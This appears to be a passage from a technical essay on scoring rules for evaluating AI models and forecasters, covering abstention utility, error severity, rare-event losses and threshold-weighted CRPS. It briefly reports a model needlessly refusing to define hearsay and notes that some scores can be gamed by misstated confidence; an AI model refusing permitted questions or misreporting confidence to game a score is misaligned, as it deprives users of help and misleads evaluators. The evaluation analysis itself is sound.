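The costs imply a rule for when to answer. If a question has an answer and the model's candidate is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average and refusing earns $-C$. Answering is at least as good when

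$$p\ge\frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With $C=2$, the model should answer only if it is at least 70% sure when an error costs 9, and 97% sure when it costs 99. When an error costs 2 or less, as it does for about half the questions, the model should answer even if it is guessing. This rule assumes the model knows the question is answerable. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, and an error costs 2, the model should refuse unless it is certain that its answer would be right if the question were answerable.

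Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. These are six of them, with a utility score that runs from 0 to 1 (higher is better):

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Correct refusals | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
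| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

Higher accuracy did not reliably mean higher utility. GPT-5.6 Sol got the most answerable questions right of all 20 models but came fourteenth on utility, because it answered too many questions it should have refused. One of these asked for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, without giving a diagnosis. Sol chose a drug, and Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer. But Gemini also declined to give the standard legal definition of hearsay, which Sol gave correctly. Extra reasoning time raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions by 13 points, but its correct refusals fell by 24 points and its utility score fell to 0.691.

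It is less clear how much of this is due to the individual costs. A plain average of the two accuracy columns, which ignores the costs, gives the same top eight models as the utility score. Most of the contrast with ordinary accuracy may therefore come from giving credit for refusals. Scoring the same responses with one cost for all questions would help separate the two effects.

The utility score is also not a proper score for probabilities. It ranks a model's responses by a confidence number, keeps the top ones, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the resulting utility over every possible cutoff. Only the order of the responses affects the score, as with the AUROC. (In the main test, the confidence number was 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal.) Ranking by the true probability of being right can put responses in the wrong order. An answer that is 95% likely to be right on a question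 with $L=99$ has an expected utility of $-4$, while a 60% answer with $L=1$ has $+0.2$ and should rank higher. A model that reports its true confidence in both therefore gets a worse expected score than one that reports less than 60% on the first.

To reward honest confidence, an evaluator could instead use $L$ as a stake weight and score each stated confidence $p$ with $L(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answers would have to be fixed first. Otherwise a model could give a wrong answer on purpose, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score of 0.

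If a model reports honest probabilities, users can apply the threshold themselves. Leaving this to the model may not work. When Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the consequences of an error before answering, the effects were inconsistent. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of small open models an exact threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstentions (−0.8 percentage points). Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by never answering.

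Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to an estimate of the chance that each answer was right. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers, but the estimate has to be good. At a threshold of 75%, an estimate calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another did worse than the "I abstain" line alone.

### When people disagree about the weights

Any positive stake weights keep a score proper, so a proper score can still have the wrong weights. To check the stakes that seven model judges assigned to questions in UtilityBench, 25 graduate students rated 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The students' and models' rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Six of the seven judges were also among the 20 models tested. They didn't rate the stakes of their own answers, but a model that fails to see why a question is dangerous might both rate its stakes too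 low and answer it carelessly.

How heavily to penalize a needless refusal is also a matter of opinion. Lei and colleagues recalculated the utility scores with the penalty $C$ set to values from 0 to 64. The ranking barely changed between 0.5 and 4, shifted more noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16 onward, where models that answer more freely did better. A company with plenty of support staff and one with none could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same results.

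When comparing two systems with only one weight in dispute, it is often enough to report the weight at which the ranking flips, which is 2.1 in the coin-flip example. Someone who thinks the rare events matter between 3 and 100 times as much as the coin-flips doesn't need a more precise weight, but someone whose range is 1 to 10 can't yet say which forecaster is better.

When several weights are disputed, one can calculate the smallest and largest difference between two systems' total weighted scores across all the weights people consider reasonable. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), a study of economic models, does this in a related setting. If the smallest difference is positive, the ranking holds for all of those weights. If each weight has its own range, only the ends of the ranges need checking, because the difference is linear in each weight.

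A simpler option is to try a grid of weights. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of AI doctors in simulated consultations, divided the total weight among three outcomes in 66 ways, and its ranking of four models was the same in 60 of them. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures the harm done when models withhold medical help, weights scenarios from 1 to 4 by urgency and reports that three of its hypotheses hold with or without the weights.

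Such checks sometimes show that the weights matter a great deal. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) used language models to set priorities for hospital planning. Allowing for uncertainty in those priorities changed the chosen plan in 15 of 22 comparisons.

Putting heavier weights on dangerous cases can make a test easier. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) weighted questions about medical images by potential harm, using tiers that a language model drafted and no clinical expert validated. On one of its three datasets, the models did better on high-harm tasks such as diagnosing disease than on low-harm tasks such as grading image quality, so steeper weights raised their scores. Reporting unweighted results for each harm level alongside the weighted total shows when this happens.

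### When the severity is known only afterwards

UtilityBench treats all wrong answers to a question as equally harmful, though some can do much more harm than others. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models and graded the severity of each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case). Wang then applied a formula from earthquake research, in which the number of errors of at least severity $m$ is proportional to $10^{-bm}$. When the slope $b$ is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer; when $b$ is 0.6, it makes them only about four times rarer, so the distribution has a heavier tail of severe errors.

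Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes according to human ratings, compared with 31 according to ratings by model judges. Wang's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, is a poor one. Both models erred on 58.6% of questions, and their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12, but Wang fitted DeepSeek's slope to all its errors and Ministral's only to errors of severity 2.5 or more. When fitted to all errors, Ministral's slope is 0.53. The two models also made major errors (severity 3 or more) at practically the same rate, 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions.

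Direct counts are better evidence. Qwen3-Next-80B and Mistral-Medium-3 both erred about 59% of the time, but Qwen made about 3,300 major errors per million questions and Mistral about 7,600. These rates rest on small counts, roughly 13 and 30 major errors in 4,000 questions each. Across all pairs with similar error rates, Wang found 58 with a statistically significant difference in major errors. So models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they make major errors. The paper describes differences of an order of magnitude, but the largest gap in its table between such models is about 3.5 times.

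Several of Wang's pre-registered predictions failed. One was that errors on easy questions would predict the number of major errors on hard ones. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.44, short of the required 0.75. Only 4 of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and most of the 21 were too low. The ranking of models by slope also did not hold when Wang merged the nine severity grades into fewer levels, and the relationship between a model's size and its slope changed direction depending on which errors the fit included. For someone concerned with disasters, the failure to predict major errors is probably the most important result, because a model's minor errors were a poor guide to how many major ones it would make.

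These severity grades depend on the outcome, so an evaluator can't safely use them to weight a model's forecasts of its own errors. The evaluator can instead weight each forecast by the average severity of past errors on similar questions, which is valid because that average is known in advance.

An average is still a crude substitute when losses vary widely. A 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million have the same expected loss, but an insurer would need very different reserves for them. In such cases the forecast has to give a probability distribution over the possible losses, including no loss, which the evaluator can then score against the loss that occurred.

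## Choosing a score for yes-or-no events of very low probability

Stake weights determine how much each case counts, but not how much each kind of error counts within a case. Suppose a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing this year. One forecaster says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, so both are off by a factor of ten. The Brier score penalizes the first forecaster 100 times as heavily as the second. Some other proper scores penalize the two about equally, or the second more.

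Merkle and Steyvers note in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that researchers often find the choice of proper score makes little difference, but usually after comparing only a few popular ones. When they applied a much wider range of proper scores to forecasts of world events, the conclusions varied greatly depending on the score.

### The decisions behind a score

Suppose a precaution costs $2,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost. More generally, if a false alarm costs $F$ and a miss costs $M$, both compared with making the right decision, a user should act when

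$$p>t=\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Here $F$ is $2,000 and $M$ is $998,000, since a user who does nothing at least saves the price of the precaution.

Now suppose the true chance is 0.1%, so this user should do nothing. A forecast of 1% leads the user to take the precaution, which wastes $1,000 on average, but a forecast of 0.01% does no harm. Another user can get the same protection for $200 and so has a threshold of 0.02%. The 1% forecast does this second user no harm, but the 0.01% forecast costs them $800 on average, because they pass up $1,000 worth of protection that costs $200. Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a risk therefore depends on the user's threshold.

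A proper score adds up these losses over users with different thresholds. Measure each user's losses in units of the disaster, so that a false alarm costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$, and let $w(t)$ be the weight on users with threshold $t$. If the event happens, the users who lose are those with thresholds above the forecast $p$, because they did nothing. If it doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below $p$ lose, because they acted needlessly. The two totals are

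$$S(p,1)=\int_p^1(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt,\qquad S(p,0)=\int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt.$$

Any score built this way is proper, because every user in the sum does best with the true probability. More surprisingly, practically every proper score for yes-or-no events has this form. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short proof for smooth scores. If the true probability is $q$ and reporting $q$ is best, the expected score must have zero slope there:

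$$q\,S'(q,1)+(1-q)\,S'(q,0)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{S'(q,0)}{q}=-\frac{S'(q,1)}{1-q}.$$

This common value, written $w(q)$, can't be negative, because the expected score would then improve as the forecast moved away from the truth. Integrating the two slopes gives the two formulas above, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons. M. J. Schervish proved a more general version in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that also covers scores with jumps, such as accuracy, which puts all its weight on the single threshold of 50%.

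The same reasoning gives the price of an error. If the truth is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, only users with thresholds between the two numbers make the wrong decision, and each loses the distance between $t$ and $q$ on average. The expected excess score is therefore

$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

Levinstein (2017) concludes in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right score for a person depends on the decisions that person expects to face. An evaluator can apply this by asking who will use the forecasts and at what probability those users would act.

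### The weights in common scores

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, $w(t)=2$, so thresholds below 1% get only 1% of the total weight, though the users most concerned with rare disasters would act on chances that small.

The log score gives threshold $t$ the weight $w(t)=1/(t(1-t))$, which rises without limit near 0 and 1. For small thresholds this is close to $1/t$, so the thresholds from 0.01% to 0.1% together get about as much weight as those from 0.1% to 1%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares ways of combining forecasts and notes that the Brier and log scores can rank them differently because they weight thresholds differently.

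Extra weight at the extremes has a cost when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. Buja and colleagues warn that a model fitted with the log score may serve users with very low thresholds and users with very high ones, and do badly for both. They propose a family of scores with adjustable weights,

$$w(t)=t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1},$$

which statisticians call the beta family. Setting $a=b=1$ gives the Brier score (up to a constant factor) and $a=b=0$ gives the log score. With $a=b=-\tfrac12$ it gives the score implicit in boosting, a machine learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

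When $a$ and $b$ are positive, the average threshold is $a/(a+b)$, and larger values concentrate the weight more tightly around it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses $a=2$ and $b=8$ to emphasize low probabilities, so the average threshold is 20%. For an average of 1 in 1,000, one could use $a=2$ and $b=1{,}998$. If all the weight were on one threshold, the score would distinguish forecasts only by which side of it they fell on, and would no longer be strictly proper. Buja and colleagues recommend spreading the weight over the plausible range of thresholds, because people rarely know exactly how bad each kind of error would be.

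The AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, also amounts to a weighted sum over thresholds when forecasts are calibrated. But its weights depend on the forecasts themselves, a property the statistician David Hand called "absurd". Comparing two systems by AUROC may therefore mean grading them for different sets of users.

### A tenfold error in each direction

The table shows the two forecasters' expected excess scores for the dam with a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

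| Score | Weight on threshold $t$ | Forecast of 1 in 100 | Forecast of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $2$ | 0.000081 | 0.00000081 |
| Log | $1/(t(1-t))$ | 0.0067 | 0.0014 |
| Boosting | $\tfrac12(t(1-t))^{-3/2}$ | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Beta, $a=2$, $b=1{,}998$ | mostly near 1 in 1,000 | 0.00027 | 0.00025 |
| Itakura–Saito | $1/t^2$ | 1.4 | 6.7 |

When the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $10q$ adds $(10q-q)^2=81q^2$ to the expected Brier score, and a forecast of $q/10$ adds $(q/10-q)^2=0.81q^2$. The penalty for the overestimate is 100 times as large because it misleads users over a range of decision thresholds ten times as wide, and the average loss per misled user is also ten times as large.

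The log score also penalizes the overestimate more, at about $6.7q$ against $1.4q$. Its penalty for underestimating is infinite at a forecast of zero, but grows so slowly on the way there that a forecast would have to be about 2,300 times too low to be penalized as much as one that is ten times too high.

The Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech analysis, reverses the order. Its excess is

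$$\frac qp-\ln\frac qp-1,$$

which is about 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate. At small thresholds, its weight differs from the log score's by a factor of $1/t$, and this factor has a practical meaning. The log score suits a group of users whose thresholds are spread evenly across powers of ten and who would all lose the same amount in a disaster. The Itakura–Saito loss suits a group with the same spread of thresholds who would all pay the same amount for a precaution. In that group, the users with low thresholds have the most to lose, so underestimates do more damage.

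The Itakura–Saito loss is easiest to use when the evaluator knows the true probability. When only outcomes are known, the equivalent score is $\ln p+y/p$, where lower is better. A forecast of one in a million then scores about $-14$ each time nothing happens and about a million when the event occurs, so a stable average would take an enormous number of cases. The tailored beta score is much steadier, but it has almost no weight above 1%, so it barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 100 from a forecast of 1 in 10.

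### Forecasts of zero

A single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% can make an average log score infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score (0.184) than Trinity College Dublin (0.193). On the log score, Trinity got 0.587 and the Korean agency got infinity, because at least one of the agency's forecasts was 0% or 100% and wrong.

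The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score because it makes calling a very improbable event impossible "an unforgivable sin". He also thought it gave too much weight to small differences between small probabilities. The first objection is good, since an infinite penalty makes the rest of a forecaster's record irrelevant. The second is weaker for disasters, because the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million could determine whether anyone should live below a dam, even though it is small on the Brier scale.

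Engineers usually avoid infinite scores by clipping, which means replacing any probability below a floor with the floor. Turtel and colleagues clip forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the log penalty to about 6.9, and they acknowledge that this weakens the penalty for overconfidence about unlikely events. The floor probably does little harm there, since more than a quarter of their questions resolved to yes, but in a test of rare disasters it would remove most of the information. The clipped score is still proper, but it is not strictly proper below the floor, because all forecasts at or below the floor get the same score. A forecaster who says 1 in a million therefore scores no better than one who says zero.

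The floor should therefore be well below the smallest probability that matters, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing any results. A lower floor also raises the largest possible log penalty when an event occurs, from 6.9 with a floor of 1 in 1,000 to 20.7 with a floor of 1 in a billion.

### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Forecasts of zero are a practical problem in research on rare language model outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model produces a particular output on random input. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss because it is proper and depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the truth. With squared error, an estimate of $10^{-10}$ when the truth is $10^{-100}$ would incur a negligible penalty, although it is too high by a factor of $10^{90}$.

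The Itakura–Saito loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, however, and many of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c+b$, choosing the three constants to minimize the loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. They propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss instead:

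$$B_\varepsilon(q\mid p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

This is the excess-score formula from above with the weight $w(t)=(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$. The small positive constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight finite at zero, so an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how the loss treats overestimates and underestimates. To score many events together, Parulekar and Liu take the average

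$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{\,\alpha-2-\gamma}\,B_\varepsilon(q_i\mid p_i).$$

With $\gamma=0$, a tenfold error counts about the same whether the true probability is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. With $\gamma=1$, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

These are the losses for a tenfold error when $\gamma=0$ and $\varepsilon$ is negligible:

| $\alpha$ | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Equivalent for small probabilities |
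|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.405 | Brier score |
| 1 | 6.70 | 1.40 | Log score |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Boosting score |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | Itakura–Saito loss |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | |
| 4 | 0.162 | 284 | |

At $\alpha=1.5$, errors in the two directions produce exactly the same loss if $\varepsilon$ is zero, and nearly the same loss if $\varepsilon$ is small. With $P=p+\varepsilon$ and $Q=q+\varepsilon$, the loss at this $\alpha$ simplifies to $2(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2/\sqrt P$.

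Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha=1.5$ for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The last range seems too high, because the penalty for overestimating has an upper limit when $\alpha$ is above 2. At $\alpha=4$, an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-million event is penalized no more than an estimate that is one third too low, so an estimator could do quite well on such an audit by returning 100% for every event.

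The factor $q^{\alpha-2-\gamma}$ can encourage dishonest estimates when the true probability $q$ is uncertain, because it then works like the outcome weights that make a proper score improper. Parulekar and Liu argue that the factor can't have this effect because it doesn't depend on the estimate, but that is correct only when $q$ is known.

Suppose the evidence suggests that the true probability is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-7}$. The honest estimate is the average, about $5\times10^{-6}$. With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\gamma=0$, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is $10^{-6}$. With $\alpha=2$ and $\gamma=1$, it is only $2\times10^{-7}$, so a premium meant to emphasize the rarest events rewards estimates about 25 times too low. The distortion disappears when $\gamma=\alpha-2$, because the factor is then 1. The only setting that avoids the distortion and also treats all degrees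 of rarity alike is $\alpha=2$ with $\gamma=0$, which is the Itakura–Saito loss with a finite penalty at zero.

### A ranking that depends on the asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu tested their loss on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. It uses three small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including English words, Python code and hexadecimal characters. For each combination of model and input, it includes 256 tokens, or pieces of text, that the model rarely chose as its next output. Their true probabilities ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, according to brute-force runs on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

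The two leading estimators both work with the network's internal activations instead of searching for inputs that trigger the output. QLD, from Wu and Hilton, recombines parts of ordinary activations, and GA-AMLS, which is Parulekar and Liu's own, moves toward the rare output in stages. Their average losses, with $\gamma=0$, were:

| Model | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=2$ |
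|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

With the exponent $\alpha=1.5$, GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input. With $\alpha=2$ and the same estimates, it had the higher loss in all 24.

QLD's estimates are systematically too high, especially for the rarest outputs. GA-AMLS's estimates are centered closer to the truth but more scattered, and a few are far too low. The penalty for an estimate a thousand times too low is about 59 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 992 at $\alpha=2$. For an estimate a thousand times too high, the penalty is about 59 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 6 at $\alpha=2$.

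A few cases dominate these averages. Hexadecimal input accounts for over 90% of both estimators' total loss on the two-layer model at $\alpha=2$. It also causes the near tie on that model at $\alpha=1.5$. On the other seven kinds of input, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD averaged 52.

The reference probabilities are uncertain too. An output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should occur about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its estimated probability is 48% of the true value. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the outputs with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha=1.5$. GA-AMLS's advantage is clearest for rare outputs. For the most common outputs in the test, which occurred at least 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two larger models.

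The choice of $\varepsilon$ made little difference to the comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS, but it matters a great deal for methods that return zero. At $\alpha=2$, with the $\varepsilon$ used in the test ($3.3\times10^{-13}$), an estimate of zero for an output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ gives a loss of about 3,000. With an $\varepsilon$ ten times as large, the loss would be about 300. Such methods can therefore be compared with the others, but the evaluator's choice of $\varepsilon$ largely determines how badly they do.

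### Caution in the score or in the decision

QLD wins at $\alpha=2$ largely because it tends to overestimate. A user who wants only that tendency could get it in simpler ways, such as multiplying another method's estimates by a safety factor or setting a minimum estimate. A minimum would probably help GA-AMLS more than a safety factor would, because the worst errors GA-AMLS makes are a few extreme underestimates.

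Wu and Hilton's correction suggests how much such adjustments can matter, because its constant $b$ can act as a minimum. With the correction, the methods that search for triggering inputs did better than those that extrapolate from activations, including QLD. Without it, in Parulekar and Liu's test, the search methods' losses at $\alpha=2$ were more than 100 times QLD's on every model. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had been worsening QLD's results, so the correction isn't the only difference.) Estimators should therefore be compared after whatever adjustment their users would make.

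As with outcome weights, this suggests that the system should report its probability estimate without adjusting it for caution. Users can then apply caution when they decide whether to act, each with a different threshold. The score still needs weights to identify the system whose errors do the least harm to its users, and the thresholds at which those users act should determine the weights.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a Murphy diagram, which plots each system's average loss against the threshold. If one system's curve is lower at every threshold, that system wins under every proper score, and the evaluator doesn't need to choose weights. Among the solar flare forecasts, those of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean agency's at every threshold. The curves for Dublin and the Korean agency cross, with Dublin's forecasts better for users with thresholds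 up to about 30% and the Korean agency's better above 50%. For rare disasters, a logarithmic threshold scale helps because the thresholds that matter would otherwise be squeezed against the left edge.

Putting the caution in the decision works only if users can trust the probabilities or have data to correct them. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studied AI models that return a probability instead of text, for decisions such as whether to block a prompt. The aim was to keep the share of allowed prompts that were harmful below a set limit. If a model were calibrated, users could meet the limit by allowing every prompt whose probability of harm was below it. But one model's calibration error was 0.034 on one dataset and 0.29 on another, and simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the limit in about half of the settings. A method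 that chose the threshold on separate data, with a statistical safety margin, exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings.

The limits in that study ranged from 5% to 50%. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 with the same method and confidence level would take about 2,300 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 2.3 million. Few organizations will have that much data on a disaster, so most have to base the safety margin on how far off the estimate could plausibly be.

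## Choosing a score for the size of a loss

A yes-or-no forecast can give the probability of a disaster but not its size. When losses are heavy-tailed, the size may matter more, and researchers disagree sharply about how useful yes-or-no forecasts are in such cases.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that skill at yes-or-no forecasts is a poor predictor of how someone will do when payoffs are open-ended. One of his examples is a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall could be very large. Another is the bank Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 took a position that would profit from a mild fall in property prices and lose from a severe one. Prices fell, as the bank had predicted, but so severely that it lost $10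 billion.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) extended the criticism to "superforecasting", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research program for finding and training unusually accurate forecasters. They called it a "masquerade" because, in their view, it used tournaments to assess extreme risks. They accepted the Brier score for the probability that a quantity passes a threshold, but not for the quantity itself, because a small error in the probability can mean a large error in the payoff.

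In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the program never had that goal. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the question writers aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 of these questions, the program's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

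Tetlock and colleagues also argue that accuracy and caution are separate matters. In their illustration, superforecasters who want to catch half of all events must accept false alarms on 16% of non-events, and ordinary forecasters on 31%. Policymakers can then decide how many false alarms a risk justifies. Even people who would do almost anything to guard against the worst risks must judge probabilities to decide which worst-case stories to take seriously. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody knows how rare an event can be before their training stops helping.

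*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) replied that skill at predicting the probability of passing a threshold "provides no information" on the expected payoff beyond it. Taleb and Tetlock wrote a paper together in 2013, and the two sides now disagree about whether it called their approaches complementary.

### Two risks with the same probability

Suppose a warehouse and a refinery each have a 1% chance of an accident this year and otherwise lose nothing. An accident would cost the warehouse $100 million and the refinery $10 billion. Anyone who answers 1% to the question "Will the loss exceed $10 million?" gets an expected Brier score of 0.0099 for both. But the expected loss is $1 million for the warehouse and $100 million for the refinery, so insurance at $5 million a year would be expensive for the warehouse and a bargain for the refinery.

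Taleb is therefore right that a good record on such questions doesn't show whether someone can forecast losses. But "no information" is too strong, because the expected loss depends on the probability as much as on the size. A forecaster who knows how large a loss the refinery's accident would cause but puts its chance at 0.1% will expect a loss of 10 instead of 100.

A better argument for Taleb's side is that large losses can become less likely while contributing more to the average loss, so someone who watched only the probability would think the risk had shrunk. Taleb's example is a skewed distribution (the lognormal) whose mean stays the same while its spread grows. When the spread parameter rises from 1 to 3, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 7%, but the share of the mean that comes from those cases rises from 69% to 93%.

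The 2023 reply also contains a formula that suggests a way out. For a loss $X$ and a threshold $K$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X\,\mathbf{1}\{X>K\}]=K\,P(X>K)+\int_K^\infty P(X>z)\,dz.$$

The first term counts every loss beyond the threshold as exactly $K$. With $K=10$, this term is 0.1 for both the warehouse and the refinery, and the integral adds 0.9 for the warehouse and 99.9 for the refinery. If losses follow a bell curve centered on zero and $K$ marks the top 1%, the total is only about 1.15 times the first term. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with the same shape as one in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, the total is more than seven times the first term.

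Everything inside the integral is the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as the loss exceeding 20 or 1,000. Adding the question "Will the loss exceed 1,000?" is enough to tell the warehouse from the refinery. Taleb objects that matching an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. That is a serious problem for a betting market, but a forecast distribution contains all those probabilities at once. Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme risks call for full distributions and for proper scores tailored to the decision-maker.

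### Weighting the thresholds

The CRPS already adds up Brier scores over every threshold. Gneiting and Ranjan put a weight $w(z)$ on each one, which gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The weight depends on the threshold $z$, not the outcome $y$, so the result is a sum of proper scores with fixed weights and stays proper.

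For the warehouse, let $w(z)$ be 1 for thresholds above 10 and 0 for the rest. A forecaster who gives the accident probability $p$ has $F(z)=1-p$ at every threshold between 10 and 100. The score is therefore $90p^2$ in a year without an accident and $90(1-p)^2$ in a year with one.

| Forecast | Score without an accident | Score with an accident | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1%) | 0.009 | 88.2 | 0.891 |
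| Never (0%) | 0 | 90 | 0.900 |
| Always (100%) | 90 | 0 | 89.1 |

An evaluator who looked only at the accidents would see scores of 88.2, 90 and 0, and would pick the forecaster who always predicts one. Over all years the honest forecaster wins, but only just. If the true distribution is $G$, reporting $F$ adds

$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-G(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

to the expected score, and for "never" this is $90\times0.01^2=0.009$. In 99 years out of 100 "never" gets the better score, so an evaluator needs a great many cases to separate the two.

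In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, where an extremist beat the perfect forecaster on the largest 5% of outcomes, this score ranks the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. When only thresholds above 1.64 count, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the one who knows only the long-run distribution 0.019, and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better). Meteorologists now use the score to compare AI and physics-based weather models, as in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025).

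The weights can also be based on the harm a loss causes. Let $h(z)$ be the harm from a loss of $z$, and let $w(z)$ be its slope, the extra harm from one more unit of loss. The threshold-weighted CRPS of the loss then equals the ordinary CRPS of the harm. (*Weighted scoring rules*, a page in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, describes this as transforming the forecast and the outcome before scoring them.) If a company goes bankrupt at a loss of 500 and its owners can lose no more, the owners' weight should be zero above 500. Creditors bear the losses beyond that point, so their weight should be zero below 500 and positive above it.

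With a weight of 1 above 10 and 0 below, the transformation replaces every loss under 10 with 10. An evaluator can apply it to a list of simulated losses and to the actual loss, then use any program that computes the CRPS.

### Weighting the quantiles

A fixed threshold can be awkward when cases differ in scale, because a loss of 10 might ruin a shop and go unnoticed at a bank. Gneiting and Ranjan also developed a version that weights quantiles. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 95% chance of not exceeding. If $q_\alpha$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$, the score is

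$$\text{qwCRPS}(F,y)=\int_0^1 v(\alpha)\,2\big(\mathbf{1}\{y<q_\alpha\}-\alpha\big)\big(q_\alpha-y\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With $v(\alpha)=1$ throughout, this is the ordinary CRPS again. To emphasize large losses, one can count only levels above, say, 95%.

For the warehouse, that gives expected scores of 0.0875 for the honest forecast, 0.0975 for "never" and 0.2475 for "always". "Never" is now 11% worse than the honest forecast instead of 1% worse, but the two are no easier to tell apart. The ratio of their score difference in a typical year to that in an accident year is still about 1 to 199, so luck affects the comparison just as much.

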